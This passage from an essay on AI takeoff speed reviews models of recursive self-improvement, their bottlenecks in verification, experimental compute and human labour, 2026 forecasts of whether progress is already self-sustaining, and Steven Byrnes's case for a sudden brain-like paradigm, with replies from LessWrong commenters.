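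The same history complicates the claim that trend models leave out sudden gains. At the scale of its 2017 debut, the transformer had an estimated 91-fold advantage over the LSTM. With one doubling every eight months, that equals a little over four years of progress, though an older estimate put the transformer's contribution at under two years. A trend with this doubling time fitted to 2012–2023 already includes the gain, spread over the period, so extending the trend assumes that more ideas of this size will arrive. A trend model would understate takeoff only if automated research produced such ideas faster or produced bigger ones, and would overstate it if automated research produced none.

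The Forethought notes also give a reason to expect a break in the other direction. Some ideas may work only at levels of compute that nobody has reached, in which case the past is a poor guide to how many there are. There might be far more to discover in an explosion that began after a further increase in compute.

### Where the feedback loop could stall

Automation may accelerate the parts of AI development that are easy to check and leave the rest behind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and their compute costs add up. The overall efficiency $A$ is then given by

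$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both processes have an efficiency of 1, the overall efficiency is 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the overall efficiency rises to 0.91, or 1.8 times the starting value. Even if AI makes the second process infinitely efficient, the overall efficiency reaches only 1, twice the starting value, unless AI also improves the first process.

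Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than in designing architectures. The track record fits this expectation well. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved only 1% of Gemini's training time, and agents that did well on measurable scores did poorly on open-ended research questions. A search system that only tunes and recombines existing methods could therefore start an acceleration that soon ends. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement, since a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

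Experiments are another possible bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) examines whether additional researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. It measures this by the elasticity of substitution between research and compute. If the elasticity is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with little extra hardware. In an alternative model, where researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity is about zero and compute limits progress.

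The choice between the two models depends on how many of the remaining ideas show their advantage only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with comparatively little compute, work best at scale. If new paradigms also work best at scale, the shortage of experimental compute would hinder the search for them more than the search for small improvements. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains also reduce the compute experiments need, and that researchers can often predict large results from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

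People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of technological progress. Better technology lets a given amount of compute do more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so adding more AI researchers has limited benefit if that share doesn't shrink. If choosing bold new directions is one of the last human tasks, AI's failure to find new paradigms would slow even ordinary progress. The model omits the compute needed for experiments.

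### Forecasts of 2026

The most concrete estimate of whether AI progress is already feeding on itself comes from Cunningham and colleagues. In their model, acceleration sustains itself without more people or hardware if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is the increase in research productivity from one more point on a general index of AI capabilities. The third measures how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms, and is about 6.5 on that index. For the product of the three to reach 1, as the condition requires, productivity must rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. The team roughly estimates that it has risen by 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which makes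 the product about 0.6.

On this estimate, no self-sustaining acceleration is under way, though the feedback is getting stronger. The team calls the calibration very rough, and it describes only gradual change. A new paradigm could alter the 6.5 or the rate at which research gets harder, and data from the current paradigm can't show by how much.

Economic models that look further ahead differ on how explosive progress could become. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

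Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds infinite growth harder to reach than such models suggest, because the time around the feedback loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. In Eth and Davidson's toy explosion, the seventh doubling takes about 11 days. If a training run could never take less than two weeks, doublings would stop getting faster once they took two weeks each. This would still be an extremely fast takeoff, so Ord's point matters more for whether growth could become infinite than for how much warning people would have.

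### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases his forecast of fast takeoff nearly entirely on a new paradigm and very little on automated research. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet the same unmodified design let humans learn farming, science and rocketry.

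Byrnes expects such an algorithm to reach human level on roughly one consumer graphics card, including training. Once it does anything clearly relevant to general intelligence, he thinks superintelligence might be 0 to 30 person-years of work and 0 to 2 years away. He expects this gap to be short because a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human level, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games from scratch, instead of starting by imitating human text. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before human level, and takeoff would be sudden even if AI never improved itself.

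The record of automated search is nearly irrelevant to this view, because Byrnes expects people working with small models to find the new paradigm, and language models to help only as tools. He isn't sure he would care if language models did find it, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards. The comparison of language models to ordinary tools looks weaker after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. He had cited the Riemann Hypothesis as a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found. There is now an AI-assisted proof that runs to millions of lines, though someone may still find a short one.

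Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also disputes that progress must come from a long series of improvements. In a note added in July 2026, he says language models improved this way largely because they depend on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like system would not share.

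One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom and Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models fell short, given how long neuroscientists have studied the brain. Another replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for many people to try. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later. But the second commenter thought such reasons alone shouldn't raise the probability of a much better paradigm within ten years above about 25%.

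A third commenter pointed out that several rival architectures, including Mamba, match the transformer but don't do much better, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. The reply was that the rivals may share a bottleneck because they all take the same overall approach. If so, a search that starts from any of them would hit it too.
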